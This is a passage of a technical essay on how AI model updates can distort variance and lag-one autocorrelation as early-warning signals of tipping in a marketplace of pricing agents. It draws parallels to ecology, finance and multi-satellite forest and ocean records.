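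That advice is sound for smooth curves, but the experiment did not include jumps. A moving average lags behind a jump because it still includes values from before the update. Suppose the marketplace analyst subtracts the average of the previous 50 hours. Just after the 4-point shift, the remaining series is 4 points too high, and this excess shrinks to zero over the next 50 hours. While the excess lies within the seven-day window, the variance is about 30% higher than before and AC1 is about 0.61 instead of 0.50. Detrending has cut the false rise by more than half but has not removed it. Jäger and Füllsack also do not settle whether detrending can erase a true warning.

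### Larger or longer disturbances

A level step stops affecting the indicators after one window. When an update changes the disturbances or the recovery rate, the indicators rise for one window length as post-update data fill the window, then plateau. During the rise, the variance is the weighted average of its old and new values. If the marketplace update had raised φ from 0.50 to 0.75 without changing the average, the variance would rise in a straight line from 4 to 6.86 over seven days. AC1 would rise slightly above a straight line, reaching 0.66 halfway, because the more variable data count for more. This week-long rise would look much like a gradual approach to a bifurcation.

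If the update only makes the disturbances larger, the variance rises but AC1 stays the same, even in the mixed windows. Requiring both indicators to rise therefore prevents a false alarm in this case.

The safeguard can fail if the analyst records the size of the changes instead of the share itself, as someone interested in volatility would. Mikosch and Stărică, in *Is it really long memory we see in financial returns?*, joined 1,000 values from one simulated series of returns to 1,000 from another with a larger variance. The joined series had almost no autocorrelation, but the autocorrelation of its absolute values declined very slowly with the lag, although it vanished quickly within each half. An increase in the noise raises the average absolute value, which creates a level step in the series of absolute values. If the standard deviation of independent noise doubles in the middle of a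 window, the absolute values have an autocorrelation of about 0.15 at every lag.

This has probably misled people working with real data. Mikosch and Stărică cite a study by Hamilton and Susmel of weekly returns on the New York Stock Exchange from 1962 to 1987. A model with fixed parameters implied that 96% of a shock to volatility carried over from each week to the next, so half remained after 17 weeks. When Hamilton and Susmel fitted the same data with a model that let the general level of volatility switch between regimes, the figure fell to 40%, and half of a shock was gone in under a week. Mikosch and Stărică acknowledge that other researchers read such slow decay as a genuine long memory in the market, and that it is often impossible to tell from the data which reading is right.

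Longer-lasting disturbances are more deceptive than larger ones, because they raise both indicators permanently. Boettner and Boers (2022), in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise*, work out this case. In their model the noise has a memory of its own, so that a fraction ρ of each hour's noise carries over to the next hour, while the population still retains a fraction φ of any disturbance. With fresh noise of variance v each hour,

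AC1 = (φ + ρ)/(1 + φρ)

variance = v/((1−φ²)(1−ρ²)) · (1 + φρ)/(1 − φρ)

Suppose the sellers in the marketplace use pricing agents built on the same provider's model, and the new version makes those agents hold their promotions for longer. If ρ rises from 0 to 0.4 while φ stays at 0.50, AC1 becomes 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 and the variance rises to 1.79 times its earlier value. Real slowing to the same AC1 would raise the variance to 1.71 times its earlier value. These two variance ratios are closer to each other than the ratios for a level step and real slowing are, and there is no hump to reveal the false alarm.

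Boettner and Boers simulated a system that can't tip, raised ρ steadily from 0 to 0.6 and tested the indicators for a significant upward trend. Over 500 runs, the false positive rate was close to 100%. Longer series produced more false positives because more data make the change in the noise easier to detect. Persistent noise doesn't cause this problem if its persistence stays constant. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* finds that such noise alters the size of the indicators but not their tendency to rise near a bifurcation.

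As a remedy, Boettner and Boers propose estimating φ and ρ separately. Regressing each value on the previous one gives the coefficient φ_b = (φ + ρ)/(1 + φρ), which is AC1. The errors of that regression are correlated from one hour to the next, with coefficient ρ_b = φ·ρ·φ_b. It follows that φ_b + ρ_b = φ + ρ and ρ_b/φ_b = φ·ρ. In the marketplace, φ_b would be 0.75 and ρ_b 0.15, so φ and ρ have a sum of 0.9 and a product of 0.2, which means they are 0.5 and 0.4.

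The analyst cannot tell from the calculation which number belongs to the population, because exchanging φ and ρ leaves the record unchanged, as in the red-noise model of Morr and Boers. Other evidence is needed to establish whether the disturbances or the agents have the longer memory. In simulations, the adjusted estimate kept the proper false-positive rate when the noise changed, but it missed slightly more real transitions than AC1 when the noise was white. Boettner and Boers also expect it to need more data.

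An update can also change the measurement. Suppose the logs cover every agent under the old version, but under the new one the analyst must estimate the share from a fresh random sample of 525 agents each hour. For a share of 30%, sampling adds a variance of 0.3 × 0.7/525, or 4 squared percentage points. Because this error is independent from hour to hour, the covariance stays at 2 while the total variance doubles from 4 to 8, so AC1 falls from 0.50 to 0.25. If an update instead improves the logging, AC1 rises and the variance falls.

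### Agents that become more alike

Averaging over many agents hides most of their individual randomness, but only if they err independently. If each of N agents has variance v and any two have a correlation r, the variance of their average is

v·(1 + (N−1)r)/N

With 1,000 agents, the bracket is about 11 when r = 0.01 and about 51 when r = 0.05. This increase in r raises the variance of the average by a factor of about 4.6, although no single agent has become more erratic. The average of the 1,000 agents has the same variance as the average of about 91 independent agents when r = 0.01, and of about 20 when r = 0.05.

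In a large population, even very small correlations between agents' choices can greatly increase the variance of the share. If the marketplace has 4,000 agents and each chooses the product with probability 0.3, independent choices would give the share a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. The observed standard deviation of 2 points implies a correlation of about 0.0017, and an increase to 0.0036 would double the variance. That increase is too small to notice by comparing pairs of agents.

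Moving from several models to one could plausibly have this effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the hypothesis that models with the same components are more likely to give correlated outputs. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model answered 50 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market among them was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The correlation ranged from 0.59 for Llama agents to 0.83 for Mistral agents. By the formula above, moving a large population from a model with the lower correlation to one with the higher would raise the variance of its average by about 40%.

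Agents on different providers' models are not independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, though some answers may have leaked into the training data. (It measured errors differently and used other questions, so these values do not show that different models agree more than copies of one model.) *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families may overstate a group's diversity. An update that moves all agents to one model may therefore add less correlation than the number of models previously in use suggests.

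All these figures measure agreement across questions, but the formula needs agreement from hour to hour, so they can't be used in it directly. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that agreement is always relative to a baseline, because two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree often without depending on each other. In a marketplace, a shortage that affects every agent at once acts like a hard question. If there were more shortages after an update, the agents' choices would become more alike, and the variance of the share would rise for a reason unrelated to the model.

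Greater similarity among agents leaves AC1 unchanged as long as shared disturbances fade at the same rate as individual ones. If agents on the new version also react together to news that stays relevant for hours, the slow part of the fluctuation grows, and AC1 rises too.

### A step that does lower resilience

The same update can cause both a false rise and a real loss of resilience. In the fold equation, the stable state √a and the recovery rate 2√a fall together, so any step that lowers the recovery rate also moves the average. For example, an update that cuts a from 1 to 0.25 moves the stable state from 1 to 0.5 and lowers the recovery rate λ from 2 to 1. With noise of σ = 0.2, the true variance, σ²/(2λ), doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. With observations every 0.25 time units, the true AC1 rises from 0.61 to 0.78.

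When the update falls in the middle of a window, the variance is the average of 0.01 and 0.02 plus 0.25 × 0.5², or 0.0775, almost eight times the old variance. The AC1 is about 0.95. Most of both figures comes from the shift in the mean.

An analyst who trusts this AC1 will greatly overestimate the danger. It implies a recovery rate of about 0.22 and hence a value of a near 0.012, so the population would seem to have covered 99% of the distance to the bifurcation when it has covered 75%. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula gives an expected wait of about 26,000 time units before random pushes tip the real system, but only about 30 at the inferred value of a, where the formula is no longer accurate. The step has still shortened the real system's expected wait by many orders of magnitude. Once the window has moved past the update, the indicators settle at their true values of 0.02 and 0.78.

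The table lists the cases. Unless a row gives other values, AC1 starts at 0.50, and the variance is relative to its value before the change.

| Change | Variance | AC1 | Shape over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual approach to a bifurcation | Rises (1.71 times when AC1 reaches 0.75) | Rises | Keeps rising, faster near the end |
| Level step of two standard deviations | Rises (2.00 times at the peak) | Rises to 0.75 at the peak | Hump one window long |
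| Rollout that moves the average gradually | Rises slightly | Rises slightly | Low, wide hump |
| Recovery step, φ from 0.50 to 0.75, average unchanged | Rises (1.71 times) | Rises to 0.75 | Ramp one window long, then plateau |
| Recovery step in the fold equation, a from 1 to 0.25 | Rises (7.75 times in mid-window, then 2 times) | From 0.61 to 0.95, then 0.78 | Hump, then a plateau above the old level |
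| Noise step, noise variance doubled | Rises (2 times) | Unchanged | Ramp, then plateau |
| Longer-lasting disturbances, ρ from 0 to 0.4 | Rises (1.79 times) | Rises to 0.75 | Ramp, then plateau |
| More independent measurement error | Rises (2 times if the error equals the true variance) | Falls to 0.25 | Ramp, then plateau |
| Correlation among 1,000 agents from 0.01 to 0.05 | Rises (4.6 times) | Unchanged if shared and individual disturbances fade equally fast | Ramp, then plateau |
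| Temporary fault lasting a day, shift of three standard deviations | Rises (2.1 times) | Rises to 0.74 | Quick rise, flat top, quick fall |

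## How an update hides a real approach to a bifurcation

An update can also hide a real loss of resilience. While the recovery rate keeps falling, a new model version can push the variance or AC1 back down, or distort the start of the record so much that a later rise looks like a fall. This error is harder to notice than a false alarm because nothing prompts anyone to investigate.

### Changes in the noise

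Suppose φ in the marketplace climbs from 0.50 to 0.70 over several weeks. Under the fold equation, the population has then covered about 74% of the distance to the bifurcation. In units of the initial hourly noise variance, the variance of the share rises from 1/0.75 = 1.33 to 1/0.51 = 1.96. An update then cuts the noise variance by 40%, and the variance of the share falls to 0.6/0.51 = 1.18, lower than before the climb, while AC1 stays at 0.70.

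An update could reduce the noise this much just by making agents' choices slightly less correlated. With the marketplace's 4,000 agents, if the correlation between two agents' choices falls from 0.0017 to 0.0009, the variance of the share falls by about 40%. A provider might cause this by retiring one model and offering two replacements, which would split the population.

An analyst who requires both indicators to rise would dismiss the high AC1 in this case. That rule protects against false alarms from larger noise, but here it suppresses a true one. Variance can fall even as a collapse approaches. In the model of a hunted population that Boettiger and colleagues describe, it does so while AC1 rises. Financial markets show the opposite combination. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports no slowing before financial meltdowns but suggests that rising variability could signal systemic risk.

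Measurement error, such as the error from logging only a sample of agents, hides the rise in AC1 instead. If the true share has variance s² and autocorrelation φ, and each reading has an independent error of variance m, then

recorded AC1 = φ · s²/(s² + m)

When sampling error has the same variance as the signal, a true AC1 of 0.70 is measured as 0.35. Sampling about 360 agents an hour would add that much error. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, observed the same effect in a model of a heated tube that can start to oscillate violently. Adding white noise to the model's output lowered its AC1, and they note that too much noise would bring AC1 to zero.

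Measurement error raises the recorded variance, so the variance still gives some warning. But an update that both adds measurement error and reduces the noise can hide the warning in both indicators. In the last row of the table, where the new version halves the noise and the analyst samples about 1,840 agents an hour, both indicators return to their starting values.

| State of the marketplace | φ | Noise variance | Measurement error | Recorded variance | Recorded AC1 |
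|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the climb | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| After the climb, no update | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.96 | 0.70 |
| After the climb, noise cut by 40% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| After the climb, error as large as the signal | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 3.92 | 0.35 |
| After the climb, half the noise and a small error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 0.50 |

The last row differs from the first only at longer lags. Values two hours apart have a correlation of 0.35 in the last row and 0.25 in the first.

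Shorter disturbances can also hide a rise in φ, as in Morr and Boers's model. Suppose sellers' promotions give the noise a persistence of ρ = 0.4 while φ is 0.50. By Boettner and Boers's formulas, AC1 is 0.75 and the variance is 2.38 times that of the fresh noise. If φ rises to 0.65 and an update to the sellers' agents halves ρ to 0.2, AC1 is still 0.75 and the variance is 2.34 times that of the fresh noise.

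### Updates that reset the climb

Some causes of slower recovery may build up between updates and disappear with the next one. For example, agents' memories could fill with outdated records, and operators could keep adding prompt instructions to work around a model's faults until a new version makes them unnecessary.

Suppose updates arrive every 28 days. Between them the parameter a falls at a steady rate and φ climbs from 0.50 to 0.70, and each update restores φ to 0.50. Ignoring any shifts in the average, a 28-day window gives an AC1 of about 0.59 wherever it starts, because it always contains the equivalent of one complete climb. Over five cycles, the usual window of half the record gives values between 0.58 and 0.60. Even if the analyst knew φ exactly at every hour, Kendall's τ over the whole record would be only 0.20. Pairs of values from the same cycle always rise, but they make up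 only a fifth of all pairs, and the rest rise as often as they fall. Chen and colleagues' stationary simulations easily produced τ values of that size by chance.

The flat chart doesn't show how much the population depends on the next release. If a keeps changing at the same rate, it reaches zero 38 days after an update, so a release ten days late is enough to tip the population, and random disturbances could tip it sooner. An update that fails to clear the accumulated problems has the same effect as a missing one.

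### An early jump in the average

A level step early in the record inflates AC1 and variance in the first windows, which makes later windows look more stable. Suppose the analyst has 28 days of data, uses 14-day windows, and an update on day 7 lifts the average share by 4 points, or two standard deviations. The step doubles the measured variance in the first window and raises its AC1 to 0.75, although the true AC1, φ, is 0.50. From day 14 the population recovers more and more slowly from disturbances, and the last window gives a true AC1 of 0.65. The measured AC1 therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.65 while the true value rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

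AC1 actually rises from 0.50 to 0.65, but the chart shows it falling from 0.75 to 0.65. The variance falls from 8 to about 5.2, and Kendall's τ for AC1 is about −0.4. Judging by the last window alone, the population has covered about 61% of the distance to the bifurcation, while both indicators have fallen. Three-day windows would contain the jump for only three days and leave most of the later rise visible, but each value would be much noisier.

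### Steps past the threshold

In all these cases the recovery rate falls gradually, which gives a warning signal that an update can hide. An update can also carry the population past the bifurcation in one step. In the fold equation, suppose a has been 0.25 for months. The stable state is 0.5, the recovery rate is 1, and neither indicator has any trend. If an update then moves a to −0.1, the stable state disappears. No analysis of the earlier data could have given a warning, because the population was not approaching the bifurcation before the update.

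The collapse still takes time. From 0.5, x needs about 6.4 time units to fall to −0.5, the unstable state at the old value of a. If the marketplace's φ of 0.50 corresponds to the old recovery rate, this takes about nine hours. If the provider restores the old version before then, x climbs back to 0.5, but if it does so later, x keeps falling. *No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, 2021) describes the same possibility for ecosystems that respond slowly, where managers may still catch the system "in free fall" after it has passed the tipping point.

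A smaller overshoot gives more time but is harder to see. If the update moves a only to −0.01, x takes about 40 hours to fall from 0.5 to −0.5 and spends 23 of them between 0.1 and −0.1. The analyst could easily conclude then that the share has settled at a new level. Van der Bolt and colleagues warn that a system slowly moving to another state can look as if it is in equilibrium.

An update can stop short of the threshold but leave the population so close to it that ordinary noise tips it over. Suppose the update moves a from 0.25 to 0.0625 and the noise has σ² = 0.02. By Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula, the expected time until noise tips the population falls from about 18,000 years to about six days, though the formula is only rough so close to the bifurcation. The true AC1 rises from 0.50 to 0.71, but a seven-day window takes a week to fill with new data, and the population has about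 a two in three chance of tipping within that week.

In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's Atlantic model, which approaches the bifurcation gradually, a warning is both possible and useful only within a limited range of a. With a 50-year window, a rise in variance becomes detectable only once a has fallen to about 1.2, and detecting a rise in AC1 at that point would take a window of about 75 years. Below a = 0.4, the expected wait for a random tipping is shorter than the 50-year window. A single step from above 1.2 to below 0.4 skips that range. Close to the bifurcation, the final crossing is a matter of chance, and *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) concludes that it may never be possible to detect purely random transitions in advance.

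### Evidence from fast changes and outside causes

Experiments and simulations with different speeds of parameter change support the idea that faster change leaves less warning. van der Bolt and colleagues simulated a harvested resource and raised the harvesting pressure from 1.6 to 2.8 at four speeds, with 100 runs at each. At the slowest speed, which took about 4,000 time steps, every run showed a significant rise in AC1 and standard deviation. At the fastest, which took about 500 steps, 60% to 68% of runs did, depending on the indicator. Part of the difference comes from the shorter records, but the indicators were still harder to detect at high speeds when the records had the same number of points.

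They got a similar result by slowing the system instead of speeding up the change. When the resource responded at a fifth of its normal speed, the share of runs with a significant trend fell from about 95% to about 40%, although every record contained 2,500 points. Whether a trend shows up therefore depends on how fast the change is relative to the population's recovery. Even their fastest change was gradual compared with an overnight update.

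Pavithran and Sujith measured the warning time directly in a metre-long duct with an electrically heated wire mesh inside. Above a certain heating power, the air in the duct starts to oscillate at high amplitude. They raised the voltage at different steady rates and measured the time from when AC1 passed 0.4 to the onset of the oscillations. This time was proportional to the rate of change raised to the power −0.76, so doubling the rate cut it by about 41%, and a tenfold increase cut it to about a sixth. At every rate, the variance rose only at the onset.

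In their fastest runs, the oscillations started only after the heating had reached its final level. A population could likewise tip days after a rollout finishes, when the update no longer looks like a possible cause. The power law can't be extended to a step change, which has no finite rate, and the tube does not lose stability through a fold. But Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, also cite evidence from non-biological systems that the strength of warning signals partly depends on how fast the transition happens.

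The evidence on large outside causes comes mostly from ecology. Boettiger and colleagues describe lakes in which floods repeatedly switch an invasive floating plant between high and low abundance, and shifts in North American vegetation that followed rapid climate changes at the end of the last ice age. They argue that nobody can predict a shift caused from outside without monitoring that cause. For a population of agents, this means tracking the provider's release plans as well as the agents' behavior.

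Outside influences can remove the warning even when a system approaches a bifurcation gradually. Remo, Fuhrmann and Jäger (2019), in *On the effect of forcing on fold bifurcations and early-warning signals*, added either bounded random noise or several overlapping rhythms to population models with a fold. Recovery did not always slow before the collapse, and whether an observer could detect slowing depended on the time scale and the amount of data. Demand in a marketplace also has daily and weekly rhythms, though nobody appears to have tested how they affect the warning in a population of agents. The warning can also fail in field data, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports for the collapse of honey bee colonies.

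### Critical speeding up

Both indicators can fall while the risk of a transition grows, so a fall in both after an update doesn't prove that the new version made the population safer. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes one way this can happen. If the population is pictured as a ball in a valley, the valley keeps its depth but becomes narrower. Its sides are steeper, so the ball returns faster and strays less far, but a shorter push carries it over the edge.

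If the valley becomes k times narrower and the noise stays the same, the recovery rate rises by a factor of k² and the variance falls by the same factor. The edge is still the same number of standard deviations away, but the fluctuations are k² times as fast, so there are k² times as many chances to cross it in a given period. For example, if the valley narrows to 71% of its width (k² = 2), AC1 falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and the variance halves, but the expected wait before a random transition also halves.

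Titus and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated species that needs a minimum population to survive. As a competitor took over its territory, the average variance and AC1 of the surviving populations fell by more than half, but none of the 5,000 simulated populations lasted beyond time 871, when about a tenth of the territory was left. The simulation does not isolate the effect of narrowing, though, because its equation makes the valley's depth proportional to the territory. The valley also became much shallower, which probably explains most of the collapses.

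Slowing and speeding up can also cancel. A second parameter in the fold equation makes this easy to see:

dx/dt = a − b·x²

The recovery rate is now 2√(ab), and the gap between the stable and unstable states is 2√(a/b). Suppose an update halves a from 1 to 0.5 and doubles b from 1 to 2. The recovery rate stays at 2, so the variance and AC1 do not change, but the gap halves and the valley is only a quarter as deep. With σ² = 0.3, the expected wait before random pushes tip the population falls from about 23,000 time units to about 29.

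The update also lowers the average from 1 to 0.5, a drop of 1.8 standard deviations, so the indicators show the hump that a level step produces and then return exactly to their earlier values. An analyst who recognized the hump would conclude that resilience had not changed. The analyst would be right about the recovery rate but badly wrong about the risk.

Experiments with yeast suggest that real populations can behave this way. In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) grew yeast that depends on cooperation to digest sugar and collapses if too few cells are left. They measured the recovery rate and the gap between the stable population and the point of collapse, which they call "resilience". When they worsened a single condition, both shrank together, but the recovery rate fell faster when they diluted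 the yeast more heavily than when they reduced its sugar. Across combinations of conditions, some populations with a smaller gap recovered faster than others with a larger one.

A model update is likely to change several parameters at once, as those combinations did. The simulated communities in *Human Values Matter* support this, since their gap and recovery rate also did not change in proportion. Titus and colleagues acknowledge that if the valley deepens as it narrows, the fall in the indicators is a real improvement. The indicators alone can't distinguish this from a dangerous narrowing.

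### Blaming the latest update

Even if an update usually raises the indicators, it does not follow that a rise in the indicators usually comes from an update. Because updates so often produce false rises, an analyst may make this mistake and attribute every alarm to the most recent update. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) illustrates a similar error with a California trial. An expert calculated that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower court treated this as the chance that the defendant, who did match, was innocent, and the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

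A recent update is weaker evidence that an alarm is false when updates are frequent. Suppose half of all alarms come from real approaches, whose timing is unrelated to updates, and the other half are false rises within a week of an update. If updates come once a year, only 2% of the alarms from real approaches fall in the week after an update, so an alarm in that week is almost certainly false. If updates come every ten days, the share is 70%, and the probability that an alarm in that week is real is 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or 41%. With weekly updates the probability is 50%, the same as without knowing the release dates. Agents that also depend on other providers' models, tools and prompts may well change in some way every week.

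Even if an update did not cause the warning signs, a bifurcation may not be approaching. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations with constant parameters and examined 266 that collapsed purely by chance. Variance and AC1 tended to rise more before these collapses than in the other runs, because a chance run of losses also looks like slow, wide fluctuation. When they fitted a model of an approaching fold to the same data, the estimated drift did not differ significantly from zero in any of the 266.

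Boettiger and colleagues argue that the right balance between false alarms and missed collapses depends on what each costs, and that many false alarms can be acceptable if a missed collapse is expensive enough. Suppose halting trading for a day costs one unit and prevents a collapse that would cost 20. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real approach is above 5%. At 41%, ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of 8.2 units. An analyst who blames the latest update for every alarm avoids needless halts but also fails to act on any real approach.

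## Satellite records whose instruments changed

No study described so far has measured variance and AC1 in one population of agents before and after an update. Researchers who monitor forests from space have examined a similar problem in more detail. They need decades of data to see whether a forest is losing resilience, and most satellites don't last that long, so data producers combine measurements from successive satellites into one record. Each change of satellite has a known date, affects every location in the record at about the same time, and isn't caused by anything in the forest. A provider-wide change has the same features when its timing is exogenous.

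Producers calibrate the satellites against one another mostly to keep averages, long-term trends and seasonal patterns consistent, and give less attention to variance and autocorrelation. Smith, Zotta and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series*, examined how much the instruments alone could change both indicators.

### An artificial forest with constant stability

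Smith and colleagues simulated daily values from 1987 to 2017 using the standard continuous model with a constant recovery rate. Five artificial sensors observed the simulation on a schedule modelled on VODCA, a real record of how strongly vegetation weakens microwaves, which depends on how much water the plants hold. Each sensor added its own random error, and the least reliable sensor's error was about 2.3 times as large as the most reliable one's. The researchers averaged the sensors' readings day by day, reduced the result to two-week means and computed both indicators in five-year windows. They ran this 1,000 times at several signal-to-noise ratios, from 0.1, where sensor error far exceeds the signal, to 2.

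The error changes size whenever a sensor starts or stops, and the two indicators then move in opposite directions, as they do when an analyst samples fewer agents. Adding a sensor can increase the error. The worst sensor has 5.2 times the error variance of the best, so the plain average of the two has (1 + 5.2)/4 = 1.55 times the error variance of the best sensor alone.

Without sensor error, the AC1 values and variances within each run had a correlation close to 1, even though the system's stability was constant. This is because a window that happens to contain a few long excursions has both a high variance and a high AC1. With sensor error, the correlation was negative at the lowest signal-to-noise ratio and increased with the ratio.

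Smith and colleagues suggest using this correlation as a rough gauge of bias in real records, since a negative value is a sign of changes in the instruments. They take a positive value to mean that changes in the vegetation outweigh changes in the error. However, a positive value does not show that resilience changed, because their error-free system gave a value near 1 even though its resilience was constant.

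### The order of averaging

Researchers often summarise a region in a single curve. One way is to compute the indicators for every location and then average them. In the simulation, this gave a strongly negative correlation at every signal-to-noise ratio, even where the individual runs had positive ones. The other way is to average the records first and compute the indicators from the result, which gave positive correlations at the higher ratios. (Smith and colleagues used medians in both cases.)

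A change in logging can have the same effect on records of AI agents. Suppose an analyst follows 1,000 separate marketplaces. In each, the share of agents choosing the product has a variance of 4 and an AC1 of 0.50, and the logs add an independent error with a variance of 0.8. Better logging then halves the error variance, so in each marketplace the recorded variance falls from 4.8 to 4.4 and the recorded AC1 rises from 0.42 to 0.45. With a week of hourly data, the standard errors are about 13% for the variance and 0.07 for AC1, too large to detect either change in a single marketplace. If the marketplaces fluctuate independently, averaging each indicator across all 1,000 divides its standard error by about 32. Both changes are then more than ten times their standard errors, and the analyst could mistake the better logging for a coordinated change in 1,000 populations.

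Averaging the shares first doesn't remove this bias if the marketplaces fluctuate independently. Averaging shrinks the fluctuations and the errors by the same factor, so AC1 still rises from 0.42 to 0.45, although the scatter of a single series hides the rise. The bias disappears when the marketplaces move together, because averaging then cancels the errors but keeps the shared movement. If every pair of marketplaces has a correlation of just 0.05, the AC1 of the average is 0.50 both before and after the improvement. Smith and colleagues likewise recommend averaging first where there is strong reason to believe a region behaves coherently.

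### The real records

In VODCA, the global medians of AC1 and variance moved in opposite directions, as the simulation predicted. Both curves also had much the same shape as the simulated ones, so instrument changes alone could explain much of the apparent global change in resilience. However, the match was closest at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, and Smith and colleagues expect the ratio for real satellites to exceed 2, so the simulation does not establish how large the real bias is.

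The medians for GIMMS3g, a record of vegetation greenness from 1981 to 2015, also moved in opposite directions, but the record matched its simulation less well, especially in AC1. Its satellites switched to a newer version of their main sensor in 2000, which Smith and colleagues think probably contributed to the changes.

At individual locations, AC1 and variance mostly rose and fell together, whatever the vegetation type. This was true of both joined records and of a record from MODIS, which comes from a single type of instrument. Smith and colleagues conclude that estimates for single locations are reliable but that regional and global averages of them need caution. They apply this to three published studies, including one by Boulton and colleagues that reported a pronounced loss of resilience in the Amazon rainforest. The location-by-location results of these studies stand, but their averaged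 curves may partly reflect changes in the instruments.

Smith and colleagues know of no safe way to correct for instrument changes worldwide. Subtracting the global average from every location, for example, could also remove a real loss of resilience that many locations share. Similarly, an analyst who subtracts the average of all marketplaces from each one to remove the effect of a model update could also remove a real loss of resilience that many marketplaces share.

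### Keeping to one instrument

Their main advice is to use a single instrument where possible. Blaschke, Nian and colleagues (2023) followed this advice in *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest*, analysing data from the AMSR-E sensor (July 2002 to September 2011) and its successor AMSR2 (August 2012 to December 2020) separately. Besides variance and AC1, they computed the average correlation between each location and its neighbours within 100 km, which should also rise as a connected forest recovers more slowly.

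They then counted the locations where all three indicators rose. If each indicator had an independent 50% chance of rising, this would happen at 12.5% of locations. All three rose at 29.5% and 59.3% of locations in the two frequency bands of AMSR-E, and at 24.5% and 21.5% in those of AMSR2. Blaschke and colleagues conclude that the Amazon did lose resilience, most clearly between 2002 and 2011, though the loss they found is less dramatic than the one Boulton and colleagues found using VODCA.

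The benchmark of 12.5% is too low, because the indicators are not independent. In the error-free simulation of Smith and colleagues, AC1 and variance moved almost together by chance alone. If two of the three indicators always moved together, all three would rise by chance at 25% of locations, and both AMSR2 figures are below that. Blaschke and colleagues describe all four figures as more than double 12.5%, which is wrong for AMSR2. The AMSR-E figures are harder to explain this way, especially the 59.3%.

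Counting locations can also mislead because one event can affect many of them at once. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* with a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which include a huge volcanic eruption in 1257. AC1 rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and variance over 24%, although a 5% significance level suggests that chance should produce only about 5%. But when Rietkerk and colleagues allowed for the eruption's widespread cooling, the result was not significant. They put the threshold at 30% of the surface for a period with such an eruption and at 13% for a quiet one. Similarly, 1,000 marketplaces whose indicators all rise after a provider-wide change are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.

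Using a single instrument limits the analysis to a short record. AMSR-E gave 111 monthly values and AMSR2 gave 101, so a five-year window covers more than half of either record. Blaschke and colleagues also warn that the results of the two sensors cannot be compared directly. An analyst who treats each segment between model updates separately faces the same limits, and more frequent releases make the segments shorter.

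Consistent data do not guarantee that AC1 measures recovery. *Physiological fidelity of a satellite-derived forest resilience indicator in the Amazon* (Song, Knighton and colleagues, 2026) compared AC1 from Landsat images with field measurements of how close trees come to drought damage. Across nine forest plots, the field measurements explained up to 57% of the differences in satellite-derived resilience. Values two months apart worked best, because monthly values were too similar to one another and quarterly values missed the recovery. Part of this result may be due to chance, since the study had only nine plots and searched over seven vegetation indices, three time intervals and window lengths from one to seven years.

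### Records that fill up over time

A record can also change gradually, as observations become more frequent. Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints of the Atlantic*, studied this in the ocean data that researchers use to judge the stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the current system that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen modelled. The number of sea-surface temperature measurements has grown roughly exponentially over 150 years, which reduces scatter because the average of n measurements has an error variance proportional to 1/n. In all three temperature records they studied, the variance fell markedly from 1850 to the 1950s, and they think growing coverage is the likely cause.

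They also estimated the recovery rate with a method that allows for changing noise, and found that recovery had slowed. To test how much this result depended on errors in the data, they repeated the calculation on many plausible versions of each of the three records. The slowing was significant at the 5% level in 86%, 65% and 51% of the versions, respectively.

The salinity record has a more unusual problem, which comes from how its producers fill in months without measurements. They use the long-term average plus 0.9 times the previous month's deviation from it. After an isolated measurement, the filled values therefore fade with an AC1 of 0.9, whatever the ocean was doing. Most of the Atlantic had very few measurements before the 1950s, so this method forces the early AC1 to about 0.9. As real data replace the filled values, the indicator seems to rise if the ocean's true AC1 is higher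 than 0.9 and to fall if it is lower. An apparent fall could hide real slowing.

To deal with this, Ben-Yami and colleagues generated artificial series with constant properties and gave them the same poorly observed months and filling rule as the real record. The variance of salinity had risen significantly across the whole Atlantic when compared with ordinary artificial series, but nowhere when compared with the modified ones. The slowing of recovery was significant in almost the same regions under both comparisons. This method suits agents well because an analyst can write known updates, outages and logging changes into the artificial series.

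Missing data can also make the indicators disagree at random. *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* compares two estimates of the recovery rate, one from AC1 and one from the variance, and finds that missing values and outliers make the two agree less. Agent logs contain both, for instance when an outage stops trading or one agent places an extremely large order.

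### How far the comparison with agents holds

Changing a satellite's sensor doesn't change the forest, so any step it causes in the indicators is false, but a model update changes the agents themselves, so a step on the update date may be a real change in resilience. For the same reason, holding the model constant is less informative than holding the sensor constant. AMSR-E observed the whole Amazon, whereas an analyst who pins some agents to the old version learns only how those agents behave while the rest of the population runs the new one.

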